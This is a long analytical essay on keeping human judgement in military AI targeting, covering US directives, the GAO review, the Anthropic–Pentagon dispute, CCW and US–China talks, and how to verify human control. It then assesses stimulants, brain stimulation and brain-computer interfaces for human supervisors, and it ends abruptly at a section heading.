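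American officials say the vagueness is deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the mission. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) over a city. This is sensible, but the directive sets no minimum for either weapon, so two commanders could both comply while one required ten times as much checking as the other.

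The directive sets firmer rules on procedure. Weapons must pass realistic tests and a legal review. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Some defensive weapons supervised by an operator are exempt from this approval.

The Lieber Institute's article also says that operators must be able to override a weapon when necessary. The directive's definitions don't require this. They treat weapons that an operator can override as one kind of autonomous weapon, so other kinds could include weapons that nobody can override.

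Targeting doctrine mostly governs software that only nominates targets, as Maven does. The US military revised that doctrine in April 2026, according to Bloomberg. Doctrine constrains commanders less than a directive does, because they may depart from joint doctrine when they judge the circumstances exceptional. At the time of the Minab strike, two months before the revision, vetting the intelligence behind a target was optional. A revision would close that gap only if it made vetting compulsory and commands had the staff to do it.

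### How closely developers follow the Pentagon's guidelines

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on them and asked, among other things, about six "Responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in 2021. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

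- Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service.

The six who identified risks are the least worrying, because a team that reports a risk has at least looked for one. The three who didn't know about monitoring are a bigger concern. A detector that passes every test in the desert may still fail in snow, so someone has to monitor how it performs in winter.

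Ten projects are too few to estimate how many of the 300 have these problems, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey covered developers, so it offers no direct evidence about the officers who approve strikes.

The tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps to teach them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, leaving about one person for every 100 projects. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify the oversight office's duties and deal with the understaffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

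Filling the seven empty posts might well save time, because officials told the GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Even someone who agrees has little reason to leave the posts empty.

Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. If it does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary",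 according to the memo.

The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems at scale. The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, doesn't mention human judgement, but it doesn't need to, because Directive 3000.09 applies across the department and many of the drones will presumably have remote pilots anyway. However, the command will put the people under pressure to field drones quickly in one headquarters, while the office that teaches caution is down to three people.

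### What Congress has passed

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, but neither act requires a person to approve a strike.

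In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that would go further: the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. They are meant to preserve human accountability and judgement and protect the skills of people who work with AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A later defence secretary could therefore loosen the standard in Directive 3000.09 by rewriting the directive, and would only have to tell Congress.

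In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI urged Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences that have to react at once. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can only rubber-stamp what the machine proposes.

Five seconds is too little time for a real check, though. Even the 20 or so that an Israeli officer described spending on each of Lavender's targets were too few. At five seconds each, one person could legally approve 720 strikes an hour. The proposal would still make approval by a person the normal arrangement, and a commander would have to make a deliberate exception to go without it. But it would be almost no guarantee that the person had thought about the target.

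ARI's other proposal is more promising. Before winning a Pentagon contract, a supplier would have to document what tests it had run, what data the system was trained on, and how the system was known to fail. Analysts would then know when to check the system's output more closely.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude is used in Maven, tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected the restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute.

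Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. Anthropic did not claim that the weapons are always wrong, and better models could remove its objection.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. Commanders also can't base plans on a component whose maker may object to a mission. ARI says the department wants to keep every capability available now and not accept Anthropic's guardrails. But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for one purpose, and the Pentagon was free to buy another model for that.

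The two sides disagreed largely because existing rules do not prohibit what Anthropic feared. American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, so "any lawful use" includes them.

OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If those requirements are for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the agreement adds little to what the Pentagon already required of itself. It may also offer no protection if the Pentagon changes the policy, unless the contract binds it to the earlier wording.

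The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued the Trump administration in March 2026. US forces were using Claude in the war against Iran during the dispute. The lawsuit is about how the government treated a supplier, so it is a poor guide to how much human control a weapon needs.

Neither side's position would have changed Claude's reported work in Maven, because a person approves the strike and so the weapon is not fully autonomous. Anthropic's restriction applies only when nobody approves the strike, so an officer could approve a target in 20 seconds without violating it. But people approved the strikes in the recorded disasters in Minab and, if the Israeli officers are right, Gaza.

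### The review conference in Geneva

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November.

The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

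Many had wanted the conference to do more. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

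The large majority did not get its way because the CCW decides by consensus, which lets a few states block the others. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule. Consensus also means that no vote recorded which states blocked a stronger mandate. The United States had opposed fixed standards throughout the preparatory talks. Russia was one of three states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2024.

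At the experts' session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". An investigator can test for control by asking whether anyone could have stopped the weapon. Good faith describes the officer's state of mind, so an officer who sincerely trusted a bad recommendation might meet the American standard.

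According to the Lieber Institute, the American delegation makes the same arguments at every meeting:

1. The law of war already demands human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. Fixed standards would hamper American forces against enemies who don't observe them.
3. Commanders, operators and legal advisers remain accountable at every stage of a weapon's life.

The first is right about the law, but the law doesn't specify how long an officer must look or what she must see. The article concedes that "appropriate" judgement can become a formality when there are very many recommendations. The third has the same weakness, because an officer can be formally accountable for a decision she had no real chance to make.

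The second argument is the strongest, but it is partly an argument for a treaty, since a treaty would also limit the enemies who joined it. The argument's strength depends on whether anyone could tell if those enemies were cheating.

The article also warns that a strict standard could force operators to work in constant manual mode. That is true of some proposals, but the four versions of meaningful human control that DiNapoli compared show that a standard can also require good testing and knowledge of the target without requiring a person to fire the weapon manually.

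Even if the experts agree on a binding protocol in 2028, it would bind only the states that accept it. It would probably not cover decision-support software such as Maven or Lavender, since the talks are about weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. A state could therefore accept the protocol and still set no limit on how quickly its army approves the software's recommendations.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

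On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, in The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). On other military uses of AI, the leaders said only that countries should develop the technology prudently and responsibly.

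The statement is narrow, but both governments published it and its scope is fairly clear. It does not prohibit AI from interpreting warning sensors or writing the advice a leader reads before deciding, so a president could launch because software mistook sunlight for missiles without violating it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

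These sentences don't mean the same thing. If people must take part in any military decision that AI makes, a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode may already break the agreement. If the agreement only stops AI from launching a major operation, it prohibits almost nothing that anyone does. Trump himself ordered the attack on Iran, so a human would have been involved even if software had then picked and approved all of the first 1,000 targets. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as "major".

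The Chinese account also differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official report of the meeting, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is a wish about AI in general, and the report doesn't mention military decisions. It presents the wish as Xi's remark, not as something the two men agreed.

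No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

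On the same day, China, Russia and the United States issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. There was no written declaration on military AI, which suggests that the leaders had agreed on a sentiment but had not yet worked out what it required.

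The United States and China can work this out in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they agreed to in September, which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also wants concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Negotiators could test any wording by asking whether it would have changed the outcome of those scenarios.

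### Why outsiders can't easily check

Arms inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images because silos are large and hard to move. Whether a weapon needs a person's approval is harder to check, because it may depend only on a setting. A Patriot battery looks the same in manual and auto-fire modes, and its missile flies the same way in both. Even if inspectors examined the software and found that it required approval, the owner could install another version the next day.

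The timing of a weapon's shots provides some evidence of whether a person approved them. If a ship fires at 40 drones in 15 seconds, nobody approved each shot separately, but an officer may have approved the whole engagement a minute earlier. A slow response doesn't prove that a person approved the shots, since an engineer can program a machine to wait.

An inspector can use staff numbers to estimate how much time officers had to review each target. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If two officers, each working eight hours a day, approved all of them, they spent less than three minutes on each target on average. Such figures can prove that a review was too short, but not that it was good enough, because an officer with an hour for each target might still approve it without opening any images.

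The most useful evidence would be a detailed log of each review, but the army that made the strike keeps that log and could alter it. As soon as a strike is over, the army could compute a short cryptographic code from the log, like a digital fingerprint, and deposit it with a neutral body. The code reveals practically nothing about the log's contents. If the army later had to produce the log, the neutral body could compute the code again, and any change to the log would give a different one. This would expose later tampering, but it would not show that the log was true in the first place or that the army had deposited a code for every strike. Nor does a record that somebody clicked "approve" show that she thought about the decision.

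Armies would have good reasons to refuse even this. The records would reveal intelligence sources, and a rival with access to the software could search it for blind spots, as researchers did with the Go program. Some armies may also have no records to hand over. The Pentagon could not say whether AI had played a part in reported strikes in Iraq in 2024, so it could hardly have proved to a rival whether it had.

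A country's own auditors are in a much better position. Congress can give the GAO access to classified projects and staff, and auditors could test officers with planted errors. They could also check whether officers who refuse targets get worse performance reports. These checks would show whether the conditions for exercising judgement existed, though they would not prove that anyone exercised it on a particular day.

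Compliance by the United States and China therefore depends mostly on what each side wants anyway. This is fairly reassuring for nuclear weapons, because a leader has strong reasons of his own not to hand the decision to a machine. But with drones and missile defences, each side has an incentive to hand decisions to machines, because it gains from reacting faster and can't see whether the other has kept a person in the loop.

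## Ways to enhance the human supervisor and what they achieve

An army that wants to react faster but keep a person in the loop could try to make the person faster. Whether that works depends on what is slowing her down. She has to stay alert, notice what matters on the screen, take in the information about it, think, and respond. Drugs mainly affect alertness. Researchers have tried to improve noticing with electrical brain stimulation. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which read brain signals into a computer and in some designs send signals back, could in principle help her notice, take in information and respond faster. Thinking usually takes the most time, and these methods have improved it least.

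*Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), distinguishes "optimization", which raises performance up to a person's biological limit, from "enhancement", which raises it beyond that limit. Hardly any of the results below count as enhancement by that definition. The largest gains come from bringing tired people back towards their normal level.

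### Keeping tired people alert

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy. Modafinil, a prescription drug for narcolepsy, changes the levels of several chemical messengers, including dopamine and noradrenaline, but nobody knows exactly how it keeps people awake. Modafinil also lasts longer, because the body takes 12 to 15 hours to clear half of a dose, compared with four to six hours for caffeine.

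The Dutch air force tested both drugs overnight, when a supervisor might have to work. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (2022), Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues gave 32 employees, most of them pilots, 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo on three separate nights. The volunteers took the capsules just after midnight, typically after 17 hours awake, and until eight in the morning they did tests such as pressing a key whenever a signal appeared. Everyone got worse during the night, but with either drug their reactions slowed less and they missed fewer signals. After eight hours, modafinil worked better than caffeine on the simple reaction test. Neither drug significantly improved the volunteers' ability to keep a moving dot on target. There were no adverse events.

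*Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived military personnel, including US Navy SEAL trainees who had been awake for about 72 hours. The table compares its results with those of a separate analysis of rested civilians. Effects are in standard deviations. The last column converts them into the percentage of people on a placebo whom the average person on the drug would outperform, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A drug with no effect would score 50%.

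| People tested | Drug | Ability | Effect | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-deprived | Caffeine | Vigilance and reactions | 0.73 | 77% |
| Sleep-deprived | Caffeine | Complex thinking | 0.54 | 71% |
| Sleep-deprived | Caffeine | Military tasks | 0.45 | 67% |
| Rested | Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | All tests | 0.21 | 58% |
| Rested | Modafinil | All tests | 0.12 | 55% |

The seven caffeine trials provide less evidence than their number suggests, because two of them appear to describe the same 20 special forces soldiers. The number of men, their average age and the timing of the doses all match. Caffeine also mainly improved speed on military tasks. In one trial, it restored the speed at which Canadian soldiers hit their targets but did not make their shooting more precise. A reviewer deciding whether a building is still a barracks needs accuracy more than quick reactions.

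Modafinil may also make people worse at judging their own performance. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) kept 11 Belgian student pilots awake through two nights, once on modafinil and once on a placebo. Modafinil made them less sleepy and improved their vigilance at two and four in the morning. But the pilots' ratings of their own performance were related to their reaction times only on the placebo.

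Tired people usually have some idea of how impaired they are. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites studies in which sleep-deprived people became less confident as their performance got worse. A supervising officer who knows she is slow can ask a colleague to look at a target or take over her shift. An officer who wrongly feels sharp is less likely to do either, and may be more willing to overrule a correct recommendation. Van Cutsem and colleagues suggest using war games to find out whether this overconfidence causes problems in operations.

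The pilots also differed consistently in how much modafinil helped them, so an air force might test each person before relying on the drug. But each pilot took it on only one night, so the experiment can't show that the same people would benefit most on another night. Because of Covid restrictions, the pilots also did the tests at home, where the researchers had less control than in a laboratory.

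The common side effects of modafinil are minor, such as headaches and diarrhoea, though regulators have also raised concerns about allergic and psychiatric reactions. The Belgian pilots reported renewed sleepiness later. Older stimulants carry more risk of addiction. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine, which the Air Force issued to counter fatigue, bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar and killed four. His lawyers blamed the drug, but the Air Force rejected that explanation. A single accident can't show who was right, since a tired pilot without the drug might have made the same mistake.

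Davis and colleagues imagine a pill that keeps troops alert for 48 hours, so that units don't have to rotate people out to rest. Current drugs are poorly suited to that plan. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a review which found that repeated doses of modafinil did not stop performance from declining over long periods without sleep. If a commander uses stimulants to replace rest, rather than just to get through an unavoidable bad night, the supervisors will probably be impaired and less aware of it.

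### Stimulants for people who have slept

The table's figures for rested people come from *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), in which Roberts, Jones and Sumnall analysed 14 studies of modafinil and 24 of methylphenidate. Methylphenidate had its largest effect on recalling information (0.43), and modafinil on keeping information in memory up to date (0.28). Roberts and colleagues found no effect of dextroamphetamine.

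A direct comparison of three drugs gave similarly modest results. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 rested men, 16 on each drug. Modafinil made no significant difference to any measure. Caffeine shortened reaction times. After methylphenidate, the men remembered about 21 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14 after a placebo. None of the drugs significantly improved logical reasoning. A trial this small could easily have missed small benefits, but its results make large ones unlikely.

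Tests of memory and reaction time don't closely resemble the work of a commander, who may have 40 possible targets and enough aircraft for 12. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a puzzle with the same structure as the commander's problem. Forty healthy adults had to choose items of different weights and values to get the most value into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. They did this on four occasions, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo.

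The drugs increased people's effort without improving their results. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine. The nine extra seconds with modafinil could have been due to chance. On the drugs, participants were about as likely to find the best solution as on the placebo, but the average value of their solutions was slightly lower. They moved more items in and out of the knapsack, and each move gained them less. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made their search less systematic.

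More worryingly, people whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on the drugs, while the weaker performers tended to improve. Since armed forces select supervisors partly for ability, they might be giving the drugs to the people whose performance is most likely to suffer. This was a single experiment in which 40 people worked on a puzzle, so it needs repeating with officers and realistic plans. But it shows why an officer's impression that she is working intensely is poor evidence that the drug is helping.

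### Electrical stimulation and target detection

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a device passes a weak current, usually one or two milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp, or between one on the scalp and one elsewhere on the body. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire by itself, but it may make them more or less likely to fire. For comparison, researchers give other participants a sham treatment, typically a few seconds of current that causes the same tingling and then stops.

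The American military became interested because early results on finding hidden threats were impressive. Participants looked at scenes from a military training simulator and judged whether each contained a threat. *Sensing, assessing, and augmenting threat detection* gives examples such as a hidden sniper and a civilian with a gun tucked into the back of his belt. *Wearable functional near infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) and transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)* explains that the researchers chose where to put the electrodes by scanning the brains of 13 people learning the task. They found that the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area behind the right side of the forehead, was central to it.

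Falcone, Coffman and colleagues (2012), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Augments Perceptual Sensitivity and 24-Hour Retention*, stimulated this area in healthy volunteers. They measured sensitivity (how well a person tells threats from harmless scenes) separately from bias (how readily a person calls something a threat), because someone who only becomes readier to report threats will catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Among the 37 volunteers, sensitivity was higher with two milliamps than with a token current of 0.1, and bias did not change. If an analyst could get the same benefit, she would correct more of the software's errors without rejecting more of its correct labels.

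The Air Force paid for much of this work, and its own laboratory reported similar benefits. In 2014, Justin Nelson and colleagues there found in an experiment with 19 participants that stimulating the front of the brain helped people keep detecting targets during a long, monotonous watch.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find such benefits. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 experiments published since 2019 that used military personnel or military tasks. In the experiment closest to a replication, 98 Australian soldiers looked for threats in military scenes. Those who received two milliamps over the right inferior frontal gyrus did no better than those who received sham stimulation. In another experiment, 74 people, some of them military personnel, trained to search images.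 Training improved their performance, but stimulating an area further back in the brain did not improve it further.

The positive results came mainly from small studies. Stimulation improved visual search among 12 Iranian military aviators, but the reviewers judged that study to be at high risk of bias. Stimulation also improved multitasking in an experiment with eight people per group. With groups that small, a difference must be about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, so such studies can detect a modest effect only when they greatly overestimate it. The Australian experiment, with about 33 soldiers per group, could have detected an effect half that size. Its result doesn't rule out a slight benefit, and trained soldiers may have had less room to improve than the earlier volunteers.

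Two of the 11 studies gave participants a standard vigilance test while scanning their brains, but the published reports omit the scores. The two studies that did publish scores from this test found no effect. If researchers are more likely to report a test when it shows a benefit, the published evidence will make the technique look more effective than it is.

Stimulating the vagus nerve, which runs through the neck from the brain to the heart and other organs, looks slightly more promising as a treatment for fatigue. In one reviewed experiment, 40 Air Force personnel received either real or sham stimulation. Real stimulation left people less tired and improved their reactions and multitasking, but did not help with a long watch or working memory.

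The immediate side effects of tDCS are usually mild, though a few people get burns or skin lesions. An earlier review found that 39% of people who received tDCS reported itching, as did 33% of those who received a sham. Much less is known about long-term use. Laboratory studies rarely go beyond a few sessions, whereas a supervisor might use the device every day. Stimulation may also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn a number task but made the new skill less automatic, while stimulating another area did the reverse. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024) looked for such losses in American soldiers and say in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement* that few earlier studies had checked for them.

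### Reading the brain's response to a target

When a person sees something rare that she is looking for, her brain's electrical activity changes in a recognisable way about a third of a second later. Electrodes in a cap can pick up this change, called the P300, and a worn BCI can use it to sort images. The computer shows her a rapid stream of pictures, records her brain's response to each, and moves the pictures that drew the strongest responses to the front of the queue. She doesn't have to press anything, and the pictures can go by faster than she could react by hand.

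This works in healthy people. In *Cortically Coupled Computer Vision for Rapid Image Search* (2006), Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed five people sequences of images at ten per second. For every 2,500 images, the system moved 92% of the targets into the first 250. An analyst could view 2,500 images at that speed in just over four minutes. Spending ten seconds on each of the top 250 would then take her about 42 more minutes, whereas spending ten seconds on every image would take nearly seven hours. She would miss the 8% of targets outside the top 250 unless she also checked the remaining images.

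DARPA built a field version that combined a wide-angle camera, detection software and a person in an electrode cap. According to the agency's 2012 announcement, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. With the person added, the figure fell to five, and the system recognised 91% of targets.

That is a striking improvement, but it compares software alone with software plus a person. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading her brain, since a person who looked at the same pictures and pressed a button would also have removed many of the false alarms. The software also dates from 2012, and as detectors improve, they leave less for the person to sort, though she may still be useful for objects that nobody trained them to find.

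The cap is safe, if uncomfortable, but watching ten images a second is tiring, and blinks and movement interfere with the signal. A more basic limit is that the signal shows only that something caught the viewer's attention, and a school with a military-looking roof might do so as reliably as a barracks. A commander who treated the signal as approval to strike would be acting before the viewer had thought about the target at all. The signal is useful for deciding which images deserve a closer look.

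### What implants can do

An implanted BCI records from electrodes in or on the brain, which pick up much clearer signals than an electrode cap can because they are closer to the cells. A program learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements or speech sounds, then turns new patterns into cursor movements or words.

The best results have restored communication to people who had lost most or all of their speech. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had taken away most of his speech and movement, could communicate through an implant with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The system got 97.5% of the words right, and he conversed at about 32 words a minute. In a 2025 follow-up on his use of it at home, he averaged about 56. Also in 2025, Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues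 described a woman who could not speak after a stroke. Her implant turned attempted speech into a synthetic voice at about 47 words a minute in a test with a vocabulary of roughly a thousand words, and about 91 with a small set of phrases.

A healthy officer speaks at around 150 words a minute, so these devices would slow her down. Implants are also slower than a mouse for controlling a cursor. Neuralink, the implant company co-founded by Elon Musk, said in 2024 that its first participant, a man paralysed from the shoulders down, had reached 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Implants are improving quickly and may well overtake the mouse, but so far they have restored some of the abilities paralysed people lost without letting healthy people do anything they can't already do with their hands and voices.

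Sending information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a blind woman who could recognise some letters from spots of light produced by an implant in her visual cortex. A sighted officer gets far more information from glancing at a map.

Implants require brain surgery, which carries risks of bleeding and infection, and they can fail afterwards. Within weeks of Neuralink's first operation on a person, many of the implant's threads had pulled out of the patient's brain, and the company had to rewrite its software to recover the lost performance. Someone who can't speak or move may reasonably accept these risks, but they would be much harder to justify for an officer who can already use a computer by hand.

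### How much time an interface saves

Suppose an officer takes one second to read a recommendation, ten seconds to think about it and 0.2 seconds to press a button. A perfect BCI could remove the button press by detecting her decision as soon as she made it. If it could also put the information straight into her brain, it would save the second she spends reading.

| What changes | Time per recommendation | Time saved | Recommendations per hour |
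|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2 seconds | none | 321 |
| No button press | 11.0 seconds | 1.8% | 327 |
| No button press and no reading | 10.0 seconds | 10.7% | 360 |
| Thinking time halved, nothing else | 6.2 seconds | 44.6% | 581 |

Even an interface far more advanced than any that exists would save only about a ninth of her time, because she would still have to think. These numbers are illustrative, but the saving would be smaller with more realistic ones. If she spends ten minutes checking a building, pressing the button takes 0.03% of the total time.

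The interface matters more when a decision takes very little thought. If a supervisor takes one second to read a warning and half a second to decide, the button press is about 12% of the total time. Saving that time could help a pilot dodging a missile. But if a task needs only half a second of thought, a commander could usually hand it to software under rules set beforehand.

The harm from misreading her decisions could easily outweigh the time saved. When software is wrong only 1% of the time, wrongly rejecting even 0.5% of its correct recommendations can cancel the benefit of a human check. An interface that misread one "approve" in a hundred as "reject" would exceed that rate on its own. One that misread "reject" as "approve" could cause the deaths of people she had decided to spare. Engineers could prevent these errors by having her confirm each decision, but that would take longer than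 pressing the button.

Halving her thinking time would help far more, but it may not be desirable. Thinking for five seconds instead of ten is an improvement if she understands the situation faster. If she simply stops sooner, headquarters could get the same result by ordering her to hurry. None of the drugs or devices above has been shown to help people understand a situation faster, and two of the drugs made people slower in the knapsack experiment.

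### Funded programmes and forecasts

Discussions of military enhancement often mix laboratory research with predictions about what it might lead to. DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, is funded research, launched in 2018 to develop "a safe, portable neural interface system" for able-bodied service members, as quoted in The Conversation. In 2019 DARPA chose six teams to build devices that could read from and write to several points in the brain at once, with a delay of at most 50 milliseconds. Some teams planned to work entirely from outside the skull, using light, ultrasound or magnetic fields. Others would first put tiny particles into the body without surgery.

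The published results are a long way from a headset for drone pilots. In 2022 the team led by Rice University reported using magnetic fields to make genetically modified fruit flies spread their wings in less than a second. This is evidence that the physics can work in a fly's brain, but little evidence that a device could pass a map to an officer, whose skull is much thicker and whose cells nobody has modified. According to The Conversation, the goal is to have national security applications by 2050.

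*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a 2021 report by the British defence ministry's think tank and the German armed forces' planning office, forecasts developments over about 30 years. It urges planners to think of the person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft. Davis and colleagues quote its warning that augmentation "may lead to fundamentally new concepts of warfare". The report did not test any device and does not set out either government's policy.

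In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 study by the American research organisation RAND, Anika Binnendijk, Timothy Marler and Elizabeth Bartels asked military and technical experts to play through future battles with a set of imagined BCI tools. The researchers concluded that BCIs would probably be useful, especially for working with machines, but would also create new vulnerabilities. A game like this can show which abilities soldiers would want, but not whether anyone can build them, because the players start with devices that work. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Use in Warfighting*, a 2019 paper by Davis and Smith, similarly proposes ways brain stimulation might support command and control without showing that it does.

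Davis and colleagues argue that American work on human enhancement is scattered among DARPA, health agencies, the armed services and private companies, with no common strategy. They say DARPA spent under 4% of its 2024 budget on biotechnology. They want the White House to lead a national programme, partly because they think China and Russia are moving faster with fewer ethical constraints.

Much of what they write about China is second-hand. They say military medical researchers are "reportedly" pursuing BCIs, gene editing and the monitoring of soldiers' brain activity, and they predict that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry", but it published no evidence that such weapons worked.

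China's civilian work is easier to confirm. In 2025 its government published a plan to build an internationally competitive BCI industry by 2030, and Chinese researchers announced that a man who had lost all four limbs could use an implant to play chess and racing games. Both governments can use civilian discoveries for military purposes, and Davis and colleagues argue that China's system does so faster. But this medical trial is not evidence that China has enhanced any officers. Russia's capabilities are even less clear, and Davis and colleagues consider it less advanced than China and, in many areas, than the United States.

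Davis and colleagues warn that a rival's progress could force the United States to keep up. That would be a good reason to fund research and watch what others publish, but not to adopt a device before it works. Implants that let officers communicate at 56 words a minute would give a rival no advantage, because ordinary speech is faster.

By contrast, armed forces already use the drugs. French military doctors could prescribe modafinil to some pilots and mechanics during the 1991 Gulf War. Van Cutsem and colleagues list the United States, India, Singapore and the Netherlands among the countries whose military pilots may now take it when they are short of sleep and must continue a mission.

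### Sleep, training, staff and displays

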